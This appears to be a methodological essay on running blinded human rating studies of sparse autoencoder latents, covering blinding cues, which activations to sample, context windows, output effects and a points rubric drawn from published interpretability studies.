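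The design of an SAE also leaves cues, though fainter ones. A latent of the usual design can have an activation of any size above zero, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that such SAEs tend to have many weak activations. A gated or JumpReLU latent fires only above a threshold, so a histogram of its activations has a gap next to zero. The usual design also underestimates how strongly its latents fire, which could show up if the page prints raw values. Rescaling each latent's activations to a maximum of 1 removes that cue.

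Firing frequency can also be a cue to a latent's source. In the JumpReLU study, the gated SAEs had an extra group of latents that fired on 1% to 10% of tokens, while the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs (TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations) had more latents that fired on over 10%. The raters saw "summary information" about each latent, but the paper doesn't specify what it contained. Even if it included firing frequency, this would seldom have helped them identify the source. An SAE with 70 active latents on an average token can have at most 7,000 latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens, about 5% of the dictionary. A random sample of 135 latents would contain about seven of them at most.

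Attention latents are harder to disguise. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens that it selects. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the outputs of all the heads laid end to end, so the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of latent $i$ splits into one piece $\mathbf{d}_{i,k}$ for each head $k$. Their display shows each head's share of the latent:

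$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert}$$

The numerator is the length of head $k$'s piece, and the denominator is the sum of the lengths for all heads. Another panel shows how much each earlier token contributed to the activation. An SAE on an MLP output has no heads to list, so raters can tell that a page with these panels comes from an attention SAE.

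Raters would be unable to interpret some latents without the panels. One of the team's examples fires on a token that came just before "board" earlier in the passage, as when "black" appears again after "blackboard". Without the panel for earlier tokens, the rater sees scattered highlighted words with nothing in common. A study of two SAE designs on attention outputs can keep the panels, since both arms have them. In a study comparing attention with MLP latents, the panels reveal which latents come from attention, but removing them is unfair to the attention arm. Even without the panels, a latent's content would still be a cue to its source. The team found hundreds of latents that predict a repeated sequence in this way, and they suspect that only attention SAEs have them.

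The latents in the transcoder study also had a cue of this sort. Dunefsky and colleagues marked 16 of the 50 SAE latents as "context-free", meaning that they respond to one token whatever surrounds it, but only 6 of the 50 transcoder latents. A rater who guessed "SAE" for every context-free latent and "transcoder" for the rest would have been right for 16 SAE latents and 44 transcoder latents, or 60 out of 100. The rater would have needed to know in advance that the SAE had more context-free latents, but someone who trains both kinds of dictionary may have a hunch about this. Changing the layout cannot remove the cue, because it comes from what the latents respond to.

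### What "double-blind" would take

The gated paper describes its study as double-blind, but its account of the procedure mentions blinding only for the raters and calls the study "a blinded human rater experiment". The team's JumpReLU paper calls its study only "blinded".

This criticism applies more to the label "double-blind" than to the result, because a script that draws latents at random and builds every page the same way gives the person running it few chances to favour an arm, even if they know the key. To justify the label, a team would need to report that a script built the pages, that the analyst worked without the key, and who held the key and when they opened it.

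Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe their raters as experts. Experts are better at recognising an obscure pattern in a page of code, but they are also the most likely to know what a gated latent looks like, and so to guess a latent's source even when it is hidden.

### Asking raters to guess

The organisers can test the blinding by asking raters to guess which arm each page came from. If the guesses are no better than chance, any remaining cues are probably too weak to matter. The DeepMind papers describe no such check, though it would have added only a few seconds per page.

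A rater who has to guess the source after every page will start looking for signs of it from the second page on. It is safer to wait until she has finished all her ratings, then show her a random sample of the pages again and ask her to guess. She should know that the arms are equally common in the sample, or her assumptions about the proportions will distort her guesses.

With two arms and 150 guesses, raters who cannot tell the source would get 75 right on average, and between about 63 and 87 right in 95% of such checks. If they get 95 right, something on the pages is revealing the source. With three arms and 405 guesses, the average is 135, and a total above about 154 would be unlikely by chance. A small check can miss a weak cue. In the transcoder example, 60 correct guesses out of 100 is at the edge of the range expected by chance.

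A rater can guess the source of pages better than chance even when nothing has leaked. If she believes in the new method, she may guess "new" whenever a page is easy to interpret, and she will often be right if the new method really is better. The organisers can allow for this by comparing her guesses on pages that she gave the same verdict. Suppose she accepted 100 pages, 60 from the new method and 40 from the old, and guessed "new" for 45 of the 60 and 30 of the 40. She was right 55 times, which is better than half, but she guessed "new" for three-quarters of the pages in both groups, so her guesses gave no information about the source beyond her verdict. If she had guessed "new" for 45 of the 60 and only 10 of the 40, she would have been responding to some difference between the two groups that her verdict didn't capture.

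Testing the blinding in a pilot, rather than only at the end of the study, leaves time to fix problems. Two colleagues who know the methods well, and who won't be raters, sort 40 pages by arm and explain how they decided. If they used a number in the corner of the page, the organisers can delete it. If they used the shading or the kind of meaning, the organisers may have to leave it in and report how well people can guess the arm, so that readers can judge how far to trust a small difference between the arms.

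## Choosing which activations of a latent to show

A live latent may fire tens of thousands of times in a sample of text, but a rater's page has room for only about twenty examples. Showing the twenty strongest usually makes the latent look more specific than it is, because a latent can respond to one thing when it fires strongly and to a mixture when it fires weakly. In a mild case, Bricken and colleagues found that 98% of the tokens that gave the Arabic latent an activation above 5 were Arabic, compared with only 25% of the tokens on which it barely fired.

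### How the strongest examples mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily people can misread a unit from its strongest examples. The team used BERT, an early language model from Google, to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and treated each position in the list as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates, and among sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. A rater who saw only one of these lists would have written a confident explanation that had nothing in common with the explanations from the other two.

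The team then tested how often this happens. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and marked any pattern they found. They did not know whether a set held the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), or ten random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, 27 of the 33 sets from random directions, and 4 of the 29 random sets.

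The random directions did as well as the neurons, so a pattern among the strongest examples is weak evidence that a unit stands for anything. The team attributes this partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and alike.

Strictly, this illusion is about datasets rather than strong and weak firings, but the two are connected. The team compared the range of each neuron's ten strongest activations in one dataset with the range in another, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron less than any of the ten from the other. A top-ten list from the pooled datasets would have shown only the stronger ten, and the pattern from the weaker ten would have been further down the neuron's range. The team recommends testing on several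 datasets. A rating study can do this by drawing its passages from varied text, but it also has to include activations below the strongest.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in 2023 that their earlier work had concentrated on the strongest activations and paid less attention to the rest of the range, a weakness they wanted to avoid. They said that many neurons that respond to several things seem to respond to only one if you look just at the strongest activations.

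### Three ways to draw the examples

In top-k sampling, the organisers run a sample of text through the model and the SAE, sort the latent's firings by activation, and show the $k$ strongest. A larger sample gives more firings to choose from, so the top $k$ have higher activations. All arms of the study therefore need the same text. The organisers should also drop near-identical passages, since copies of a single notice can otherwise fill the page.

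Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range from zero to the latent's maximum activation into 11 equally wide bands and sampled uniformly from the bands. The annotator scored each sampled band separately, judging how well its examples fitted the overall hypothesis about the latent. The work was slow, and he scored 412 bands across 162 latents and neurons, or two to three bands for each unit.

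Elsewhere the paper describes an interval as the examples whose activations lie closest to one of several evenly spaced fractions of the maximum. If those fractions run from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest intervals are only half as wide as the others. The lowest interval usually holds the most firings, so anyone copying the procedure should state which version they used. They should also check the maximum, since a single outlier token can shift the edges of every interval.

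In quantile sampling, the organisers sort a latent's firings by activation, divide them into groups of equal size (deciles, if there are ten), and draw the same number of examples from each. An unusually large maximum barely affects the group boundaries, because each boundary depends on how many firings lie below it. But the top group can span a very wide range of activations, and raters will seldom see the strongest firings.

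### One latent, three pages

A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a latent fires 60,000 times in the sample, and its activations are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and a maximum of about 11. The share of firings above any level $a$ is then $e^{-a}$, so the lowest of the 11 bands holds $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63%, of the firings, and the lowest two together hold about 86%. Suppose also that the explanation "legal citations" fits every firing above 2 and none below.

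| How the page is drawn | Activations on the page | Examples that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | About 8 to 11 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 from each of 11 bands | Spread evenly from 0 to 11 | 18 of 22 |
| 2 from each decile | Mostly below 2 | About 3 of 20 |

A rater who applied the 80% rule from the softmax linear unit study without error would accept the latent on the first two pages and reject it on the last.

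If the raters have scored bands, the organisers can work out the other result without new ratings. Let $p_b$ be the share of examples in band $b$ that fit the explanation, $B$ the number of bands, $n_b$ the number of firings in band $b$ and $n$ the total number of firings. The score by band and the score by firing are

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_b p_b = \frac{9}{11} \approx 82\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,p_b \approx 14\%.$$

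The only extra information needed is the count $n_b$, which a computer records anyway. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about the company's 2024 study of a much larger model, recommends a note beside each interval giving its share of the latent's activations. Its example is a latent that Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The post estimates, from a reading of Anthropic's graph by eye, that the name fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations. The published examples hide this because they came from evenly spaced intervals.

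Which score to report depends on how the latent will be used. An engineer who wants an alarm whenever the latent fires needs the score by firing, because a score of 14% means about six in seven alarms would be false. Sounding the alarm only above an activation of 2 would remove the false alarms in this example, but it would also miss any real cases that activate the latent weakly. The score by band is better for testing whether an explanation holds at every activation strength, because it gives the few firings near 10 as much weight as the thousands near zero.

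A commenter on the forum post suggests weighting each firing by its activation to measure how much of the latent's contribution to the rebuilt activity vector the explanation covers. For the invented latent, it covers about 41%. Bricken and colleagues also argue that getting strong activations right matters most, because they change the model's predictions more. They can show this for their one-layer model but acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive for larger models.

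The by-firing score needs more examples from the bottom of the activation range than a page usually has. With two examples per band, the two from the lowest band determine 63% of the score. If the explanation fitted half the firings in that band, sampling error there would give the score a standard error of about 22 points. Organisers who want this score should draw more examples from bands with more firings, or use quantiles from the start.

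The sampling procedure can also determine whether two SAE designs tie. Suppose a second SAE has the same latent, but with a threshold that removes its activations below 1. The twenty strongest firings are unchanged, so raters with top-k pages would score the two latents equally. When sampled by firing, the second latent scores 37% and the original 14%, because the threshold removed 63% of the original firings, none of which fitted. When sampled by band, leaving out the empty one, the second scores 90% and the original 82%. A study of designs that differ mainly in their weak activations should not use top-k pages.

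### What raters find lower in the range

Real latents also fit their interpretations less well at lower activations, though the decline is seldom as abrupt as in the invented latent. In the 2023 study, higher activation intervals fitted the annotator's interpretations better than lower ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the latents may be slightly wrong, for example because a latent's direction is at a slight angle to the direction of the concept it should represent.

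That would spoil only the weak firings. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees, and ignore the constant that the SAE adds. If the concept has strength 6 in a text, the latent's activation is $6\cos 10^\circ$, or about 5.9. If a text lacks the concept but has something of strength 6 in the direction the latent leans towards, the activation is $6\sin 10^\circ$, or about 1.0. Weak firings can therefore come from either source, but strong ones still come only from the concept.

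A weak activation can also look wrong when it is correct. All ten random examples that activated Anthropic's DNA latent above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the latent often disagreed with Anthropic's computer test for DNA. In all but two of the disagreements shown, the latent had fired on a DNA sequence that the test missed, for instance because of a space between the letters. A hurried rater could make the same mistake, so raters need more time for weak examples than for strong ones.

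Paulo and Belrose measured how well people do at each level, using a task that needs no written explanation. The rater, one of the authors, saw five passages of 32 tokens each and had to find the one that did not belong. Four passages activated the latent, all from the same decile, with the activating tokens highlighted. The fifth, called the intruder, activated other latents but not this one, and had random tokens highlighted. The latent and the hidden decile changed at random between questions, so the rater seldom saw the same latent several times in a row.

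The 105 latents came from four SAEs trained on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, and each latent had 10 to 20 questions on average. People found the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the highest deciles, where guessing would give 20%. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Accuracy on the best latents stayed above 75% even in the low deciles, while accuracy on the others dropped more sharply. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 latents, with three to five questions each.

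These percentages include lucky guesses. If a rater always finds the intruder when she sees the pattern, and otherwise picks one of the five at random, then 64% correct means she saw the pattern in $(0.64 - 0.20)/0.80$, or 55%, of the questions. For the highest deciles, the same calculation gives about 73%. Because every decile holds the same number of firings, the 64% is close to the average over all firings. A study that used only top-decile examples would have reported the higher figure, and even that would be a harder test than a page of top-k examples. In the invented latent, the top decile starts at an activation of 2.3, far below the twenty strongest firings.

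Because the four activating passages come from a single decile, a latent that means one thing when it fires strongly and another, equally clear, when it fires weakly could get a perfect score on the task. Paulo and Belrose tested this by drawing all five passages from the same latent but the intruder from a different decile. They ran this version only on a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, not on human raters. When four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, the model found the intruder 51% of the time. With the deciles swapped, it did so only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. If most latents stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, accuracy would have been near 20% whichever deciles were used, so Paulo and Belrose conclude that most do not.

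A smaller flaw is that the intruder received the average number of highlights in the four activating passages, rounded down. When the average was 1.75, the intruder had only one, so a rater who noticed the pattern could sometimes find it by counting. Drawing the intruder's number of highlights at random from the counts for the four activating passages would remove this cue.

### Importance sampling

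Organisers can choose the examples that tell them most and plan the correction in advance, instead of showing examples evenly and correcting afterwards. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for neurons in two image-recognition models, and the method would also work for SAE latents.

Their crowdworkers each received an explanation, such as "lizard", with 15 images, and selected the images that fitted it, without seeing any activations. The team calculated the correlation between the workers' labels and the neuron's activations over all the images. This correlation falls if the neuron fires on images without lizards or fails to fire on images with them. Labelling the full set of images with three workers per image would have cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. Labelling a small random sample would have been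 cheap but useless, since most concepts are rare and the sample might contain no lizards.

Importance sampling solves this by drawing the useful images more often and then giving each one less weight. If $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing image $x$ in a uniform sample, and $q(x)$ the probability with which the organisers actually draw it, then for any quantity $h$

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

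Bands are reweighted with the same calculation. Sampling bands evenly gives each a probability of $\frac{1}{11}$. The lowest band holds 63% of the invented latent's firings, so its examples get a weight of about 7, while those in the top band get less than 0.001.

Oikarinen's team made $q(x)$ roughly proportional to the size of the neuron's activation on the image, multiplied by an estimate of whether the concept is present. Both were measured relative to their averages. The estimate came from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The team added a small constant to the product so that every image had some chance of selection. When they left out SigLIP and sampled according to the square of the activation, the results were worse but still much better than with uniform sampling. Organisers of studies on text latents could use this simpler rule or get the estimate from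 a language model.

The study covered 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs, with 90 images per pair and two workers per image, at a total cost of $720. In a trial, workers had labelled 13% of images wrongly. Such errors are a particular problem here because a wrong label on an image with a large weight can shift the whole estimate. To reduce this effect, the team used Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers with SigLIP's prediction, so the human score partly depends on a model. They also reported results without SigLIP's prediction.

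*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues) estimates that importance sampling needs about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy, and that adding the Bayesian step cuts the cost about 40 times overall. The earlier 2025 version of the paper estimated about 30 times fewer images from importance sampling alone. The later figures are better for planning, but both versions used images, so a study of text latents would need its own trial.

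In the comparison of five explanation methods, the best had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others between 0.12 and 0.16. The team thinks it did best because it was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations, while methods that rely on the most strongly activating images tend to produce explanations that are too specific. They expect such top-k examples to work better for SAE latents, which are more likely to have one meaning, but they did not test this.

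### Texts on which the latent is silent

Raters who see only a latent's firings cannot tell how often it misses text that fits its explanation, however well organisers sample those firings. In a random sample of Arabic text, for example, Bricken and colleagues found five places where the Arabic latent failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the". Another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. "Arabic script" describes well what activates the first latent, but anyone using that latent to find all the Arabic in a text would miss some.

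Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this failing for thousands of latents. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to the text that activates it. For each latent they collected 15 activating passages: the ten strongest and five others sampled with a preference for higher activations. They gave these passages to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini, without an explanation of the latent, and asked it to write ten similar ones. The sensitivity score is the share of the new passages on which the latent fires.

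In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, most latents did well. But of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A few of the 82 may have scored low by chance, because each was tested on only ten passages. A latent that truly fires on 70% of such texts would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time. Chance is much less likely to explain the 23 lowest scores.

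The low scores could also have come from bad writing by the language model, so the team ran a blind check with people. Annotators saw several activating passages and rated how similar a new text was to them. The new text was one of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the latent, one of 24 real activating passages, or one of 16 passages generated for a different latent, and the annotators did not know which kind it was. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the activating ones, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. They rated all 16 passages for other latents "unrelated" or "weakly related". In most cases, then, the latent had missed text that a person would have expected to activate it.

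Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, averaging between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. Raters who see only passages that activate the latent would not notice this difference. The averages include only fairly common latents whose passages still activated them after being trimmed to about 20 tokens. In the largest SAEs, 79% of the latents did not meet these conditions, so the averages are weak evidence about rare latents or those that depend on longer context.

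Raters can notice misses only if organisers include passages on which the latent does not fire, but randomly chosen ones rarely contain a miss. Suppose court citations appear in one passage in 1,000, and the legal latent fires on only half of them. About one in 2,000 of the passages on which it does not fire then contains a citation, so a page with 20 of them, chosen at random, has about a 1% chance of showing any miss. Random passages also make the rater's task too easy. Bricken and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest examples and random text mostly measures whether a judge can tell large activations from zero.

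Passages that ought to activate the latent are more informative. Organisers can find them by searching a text collection for an obvious phrase, as the forum post suggests with "Golden Gate Bridge", or have a language model write them, as Tian and colleagues did. Passages that nearly fit, such as a tennis score next to a court citation, test for the opposite error, an explanation that is too broad.

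Passages that don't activate the latent can help the rater write her explanation or test it afterwards. If she sees them labelled as non-activating before she writes, they help her narrow the explanation. For example, she might write "citations of American court cases" after seeing that a British one doesn't activate the latent. To test the explanation, she is shown unlabelled non-activating passages mixed with new activating ones, and predicts which activate the latent. Passages she has already seen labelled can't be used in this test, because she knows the answer.

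Every arm needs the same kind of silent passages, which is difficult when one arm consists of neurons, because some neurons are almost never silent. A rater who saw a page without silent passages would know that it showed a neuron. The organisers can avoid this by counting a passage as silent, in both arms, if all its activations are below the same small fraction of the unit's maximum.

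## Laying out the examples: context length, highlighting and output effects

Two raters can look at the same firings of the same latent and reach different conclusions because their pages are laid out differently. Suppose a latent fires on "it" when the pronoun refers to a ship, and the ship's name usually appears about 60 tokens earlier. After picking 20 firings to show, the organisers still have to decide how much text to print around each one, how to shade that text and what else to put on the page.

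### How much text to print

Suppose a latent fires on "it" when the word refers to a ship. With a window of 20 tokens, 14 before the pronoun and 5 after, a typical passage might read "until the following spring, when it went north for repairs". The rater sees twenty such passages with "it" highlighted, none of which includes the ship's name. She writes "the pronoun 'it'" and accepts the latent because every example fits. Her explanation is wrong, because the latent almost never fires on "it" in other contexts.

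The 100-token passages, with 79 tokens before the pronoun and 20 after, each also mention a ferry, a trawler or a warship. The rater writes "'it', when it refers to a ship" and again accepts the latent as interpretable. A study that reports only the share of interpretable latents would record the same result for both pages.

The score changes if the page also has passages on which the latent does not activate. In the short window, the rater sees "it" highlighted in some passages and not in others, with no visible reason, so she rejects a latent that has a clear meaning.

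In left-to-right models such as GPT-2 and Gemma, a latent's activation depends only on the firing token and the tokens before it, so most of the window should come before the firing token. A 100-token window centred on the pronoun would include only about 50 tokens before it and still miss the ship. A few tokens after the firing token are useful because they show how the text continued.

Latents can depend on long stretches of text. In every model they studied, Kissane and colleagues found attention-layer latents that respond to the general subject of a passage, such as pets. They also expected to have missed some abstract latents that are hard to spot on their displays.

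A display can't show more text than the model processed. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts displays of latents, built one display from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, although it lists the SAE's context size as 1,024. In these prompts, a latent that needs a word 60 tokens back cannot fire properly on the first 60 tokens, or 47% of the positions. One that needs a word 200 tokens back would never fire properly.

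Twenty passages of 100 tokens come to about 1,500 words and take about six minutes to read at an ordinary speed, while twenty passages of 20 tokens take just over a minute. The raters in the softmax linear unit study saw snippets of a few paragraphs and spent one to two minutes on each page, so they must have skimmed.

Organisers can choose a context length by taking a sample of latents from each arm, gradually shortening the text before the firing token, and rerunning the model each time to find where the activation falls below half its original value. If 20 tokens are enough for 95% of the latents in one arm but only 70% in the other, a 20-token window will misrepresent the second arm more often, so the window should be long enough for both. Alternatively, organisers can show a short window that raters can expand with a click, and record when they do.

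### Shading, example count and summary figures

The organisers can shade each token relative to the latent's maximum activation or relative to the strongest token in its own passage. If the legal latent has a maximum of 10 and fires at 0.8 on the "v." in a tennis report, the first method gives that token 8% of the full shade, while the second makes it as dark as a real court citation. Scaling to the latent's maximum is more accurate, but raters may overlook weak examples, so the page should print the activation next to them. It should also mark the token for which the passage was chosen, since others may be shaded too.

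The attention SAE display also highlights the earlier tokens that contributed to a firing, which takes a short calculation. Head $k$ gives each earlier token $s$ a weight $a_{k,s}$ and copies a vector $\mathbf{v}_{k,s}$ from it. If $\mathbf{w}_{i,k}$ is the part of latent $i$'s input weights that reads head $k$, the contribution of token $s$ is

$$c_{i,s} = \sum_k a_{k,s}\,\mathbf{w}_{i,k}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{k,s}.$$

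Apart from constants, these contributions add up to the activation before the SAE sets negative values to zero. For the ship latent, the largest contribution might come from the ship's name, which the page could show even if it lies outside the window. It might instead come from a word after the name, such as a previous "it", if an earlier layer had already copied the information there.

Raters are more likely to notice a latent's second meaning when they see more examples. If 10% of a latent's firings have a different meaning, ten randomly drawn examples will include none of them 35% of the time, compared with 12% for twenty examples and 4% for thirty. More examples also make a strict standard harder to meet. Kissane's raters wanted a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples. If each example has a 95% chance of fitting the pattern, a latent would pass that test only 36% of the time,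 compared with 60% if raters saw ten examples.

Showing the firing frequency would help the rater of the ship latent even with a short context window. If "it" makes up 1% of all tokens and the latent fires on 0.01%, the explanation "the pronoun 'it'" is about a hundred times too broad. Organisers who leave out the frequency to hide which arm a latent comes from need long windows or passages where the latent doesn't fire, so that raters can catch explanations that are too broad.

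Many public displays also show automatic explanations, which a blind rater should not see. Neuronpedia lists three for one latent: "references to visibility or observation of events or objects", "relating to 'seeing.'" and "seeing and being seen". A rater who reads any of these first will probably look for references to seeing in the examples, so her rating is no longer an independent check on the explanation.

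### The displays in published studies

Several teams built their pages with the same open-source tool, which *SAE Visualizer* (McDougall, 2024) describes as a replica of Anthropic's displays. The tool can show one latent with the texts that activate it most, which is the view a rating study needs, or one text with the latents it activates most.

In the gated SAE study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues name the tool but not the window length, the number of examples or the panels that their raters saw. Kissane and colleagues give more detail in the attention SAE study. Besides the panels for heads and earlier tokens, their raters saw the 20 strongest examples, random examples from lower activation ranges, and output effects. The SAEs were trained on sequences of 128 tokens, but in describing the rating, Kissane and colleagues do not say how much of a sequence the page showed.

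Readers cannot reconstruct these pages from the tool's name alone. Its version history mentions a "buffer" that users can turn off but does not give a window length. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, the developer restructured the code significantly in March 2024, shortly before the gated SAE paper appeared. Later versions added the source tokens for attention SAEs and let users hover over a token to see how much the probability of the correct next token changes without the latent. McDougall no longer actively maintains the tool and points users to SAELens, a larger library that uses a modified copy. A study should therefore report the version and settings it used, and preferably publish the pages.

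### Output effects as a second check

A latent's effects on the model's output are separate evidence about its meaning because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, SAE training uses only the activity vectors. A rater who has written "legal citations" from the texts can therefore take "F.2d" as support if it appears in the list of tokens the latent promotes. Output effects also don't depend on the length of the passages shown. If the list has "sailed", "crew" and "harbour" near the top, a rater with 20-token passages could infer that the latent has to do with ships.

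The model's last step multiplies its activity vector by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. For a latent with direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the residual stream, the estimated output effects are the entries of $W_U\mathbf{d}_i$. For an attention SAE trained on the outputs of the heads, they are the entries of $W_U W_O\mathbf{d}_i$, where $W_O$ converts head outputs into an update to the residual stream.

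For one latent at layer 19, the ten tokens Neuronpedia scores highest, from 1.39 to 1.09, are all forms of the word "sequence", such as "sequences", "seq" and "SEQUENCE". The lowest-scoring tokens, around −0.7, are unrelated fragments such as "felves", "IsPostBack" and the Russian word for "portal". Raters should know that a meaningless bottom list is not a reason to reject a latent whose top list is clear.

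Output effects sometimes help raters complete an explanation that the texts only suggest. One of the attention latents fires on an age, such as "16" in "aged 16 to", and its top output effect is "17". A rater who saw only the texts might write "ages of suspects", but the output effect suggests that the latent helps the model count upwards.

Output effects can also mislead raters. The top output effect of the "blackboard" latent described earlier is "board", so a rater might write "fires when the next word is likely to be 'board'". Kissane and colleagues tested this idea with a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a chalk-, where "board" is the obvious continuation. The latent did not fire on that sentence, but it did when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in it.

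The estimate treats the latent's direction as if it went straight to the last step, but in a deep model every later layer also receives that direction as input and can change its effect. A one-layer model has no later layers, but in Gemma-7B the estimate for a latent at layer 6 skips at least 21 of them. The list can then look random even if the latent has a clear role, and a rater may give the latent a lower score. Switching the latent off and rerunning the later layers gives more accurate effects but takes more computation.

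Comparing arms at the same layer removes some of this problem, but one arm may still have more readable output effects than the other, as the latents seemed to when compared with the neurons in Anthropic's one-layer model. If raters see output effects from the start, their ratings combine how clear a unit's triggers are with how readable its effects are. To separate the two, the organisers can ask each rater for an explanation and a score based on the texts alone, then show the output effects and let the rater revise both. Keeping the original and revised scores shows how much the output effects changed the comparison between arms.

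### A blinded test of the display

A blind study can test the display itself by holding the latents fixed and varying the layout. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this for images, using three methods to create pictures that activate each of 100 latents from a transcoder trained on DINOv3, an image model. MACO adjusts an image directly until the latent responds strongly. DiffExplainer adjusts the text prompt of an image generator. EnergyDPS, the paper's own method, steers an image generator towards higher activations at each step as it turns noise into a picture.

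The team tuned the methods to reach about the same activation as the four strongest real images. Average activations were 16.5 for MACO, 15.3 for DiffExplainer and 16.2 for EnergyDPS, so activation strength is unlikely to explain a difference in ratings.

Each rater saw four pictures per latent in a two-by-two grid, without the method's name or the latent's number. They wrote a short description of what the pictures had in common and gave a score from 1, for no visible shared concept, to 4, for a very clear one. Four of the raters were people, and two were language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. To measure whether the raters agreed on a latent's meaning, the team used CLIP, a model that represents text and images as vectors, to calculate how far apart the descriptions were, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

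| Method | Human raters 1 to 4 | Human average as reported | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Spread of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77, 1.97, 1.02, 2.31 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 0.292 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77, 1.85, 2.24, 1.31 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 0.264 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90, 2.31, 3.57, 2.73 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 0.251 |

All six raters scored EnergyDPS highest, but its lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 for the first human rater to 2.55 for the third. Averaging the four individual human scores gives 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, which differ from the reported human averages. EnergyDPS still ranks first with these averages, but the other two methods swap places.

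In a separate test, GPT-5.4's ratings of EnergyDPS pictures averaged 2.90 for 100 latents and 2.24 for 100 neurons. This 0.66 gap is smaller than the 0.81 gap between EnergyDPS and MACO in GPT-5.4's ratings of the same latents. Changing the display therefore affected GPT-5.4's ratings more than replacing latents with neurons did.

The pilot has some weaknesses that a similar study of text displays could avoid. Removing a method's name doesn't hide its style, and a rater who knows these tools could probably recognise the artefacts in MACO's pictures. The scale rewards informative images as well as a clear concept, so a method that makes better-looking pictures gains points even if the concept is no clearer. Zhou and colleagues did not have raters score the strongest real images, so the pilot can't show whether any of the three methods improves on the usual display. A clear picture may also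 reflect the image generator more than the latent. When the team used a generator trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

To compare 20-token and 100-token windows for text latents, organisers could use 60 latents, 30 from each arm, and four raters. Two raters see each latent with the short window and the other two see it with the long one, so nobody rates the short version after seeing the longer context. Each rater has 30 pages of each kind, which gives 120 ratings per window. Both versions also need control pages of unrelated text, because raters are more likely to find a theme by chance in longer passages. Someone else then uses each explanation to predict which new passages will activate the latent. If a latent fires on "it" only when the word refers to a ship, the explanation "the pronoun 'it'" would do badly in this test even if both raters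 had given it full marks.

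## Scoring with a points rubric

In Anthropic's 2023 study, the blinded annotator, Adam Jermyn, followed a six-step rubric. He formed an interpretation of each latent or neuron, answered five questions about it, and added up the points. He gave each of the 412 activation intervals he scored its own total, but judged it against an interpretation based on the unit's whole activation range.

The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 and the median latent interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues wrote that, "very subjectively", they found latents quite interpretable if they scored above 8. The typical latent interval was well above that threshold, while Jermyn could not form any hypothesis for the typical neuron. The meaning of these scores depends on how the rubric assigns points.

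### The five scores

In the first step, which earns no points, the annotator reads the examples from all the intervals and the next tokens that the unit makes more likely, then decides what the unit stands for. The annotator uses this interpretation in every later step.

| Item | Points | What the annotator rates |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0–3 | How sure he is of the interpretation |
| Activations | 0–5 | How well the strongly activating tokens fit it |
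| Output effects | 0–3 | How well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it |
| Separation | 0–1 | Whether the output effects that don't fit are clearly weaker than those that do |
| Specificity | 0–3 | How specific the interpretation is |

An annotator who is sure that the invented legal latent represents "legal citations" gives it 3 for confidence. An annotator who can't choose between "legal citations" and "the house style of one publisher" might give it 1, even though both explanations fit every example.

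The activations item is worth the most points. It covers only the bolded tokens, which have high activations, so faint shading on a nearby comma shouldn't count against the latent. The rubric doesn't specify how many examples must fail to fit before an annotator deducts a point. If two examples in ten are tennis reports that don't fit, one annotator might deduct one point and another two.

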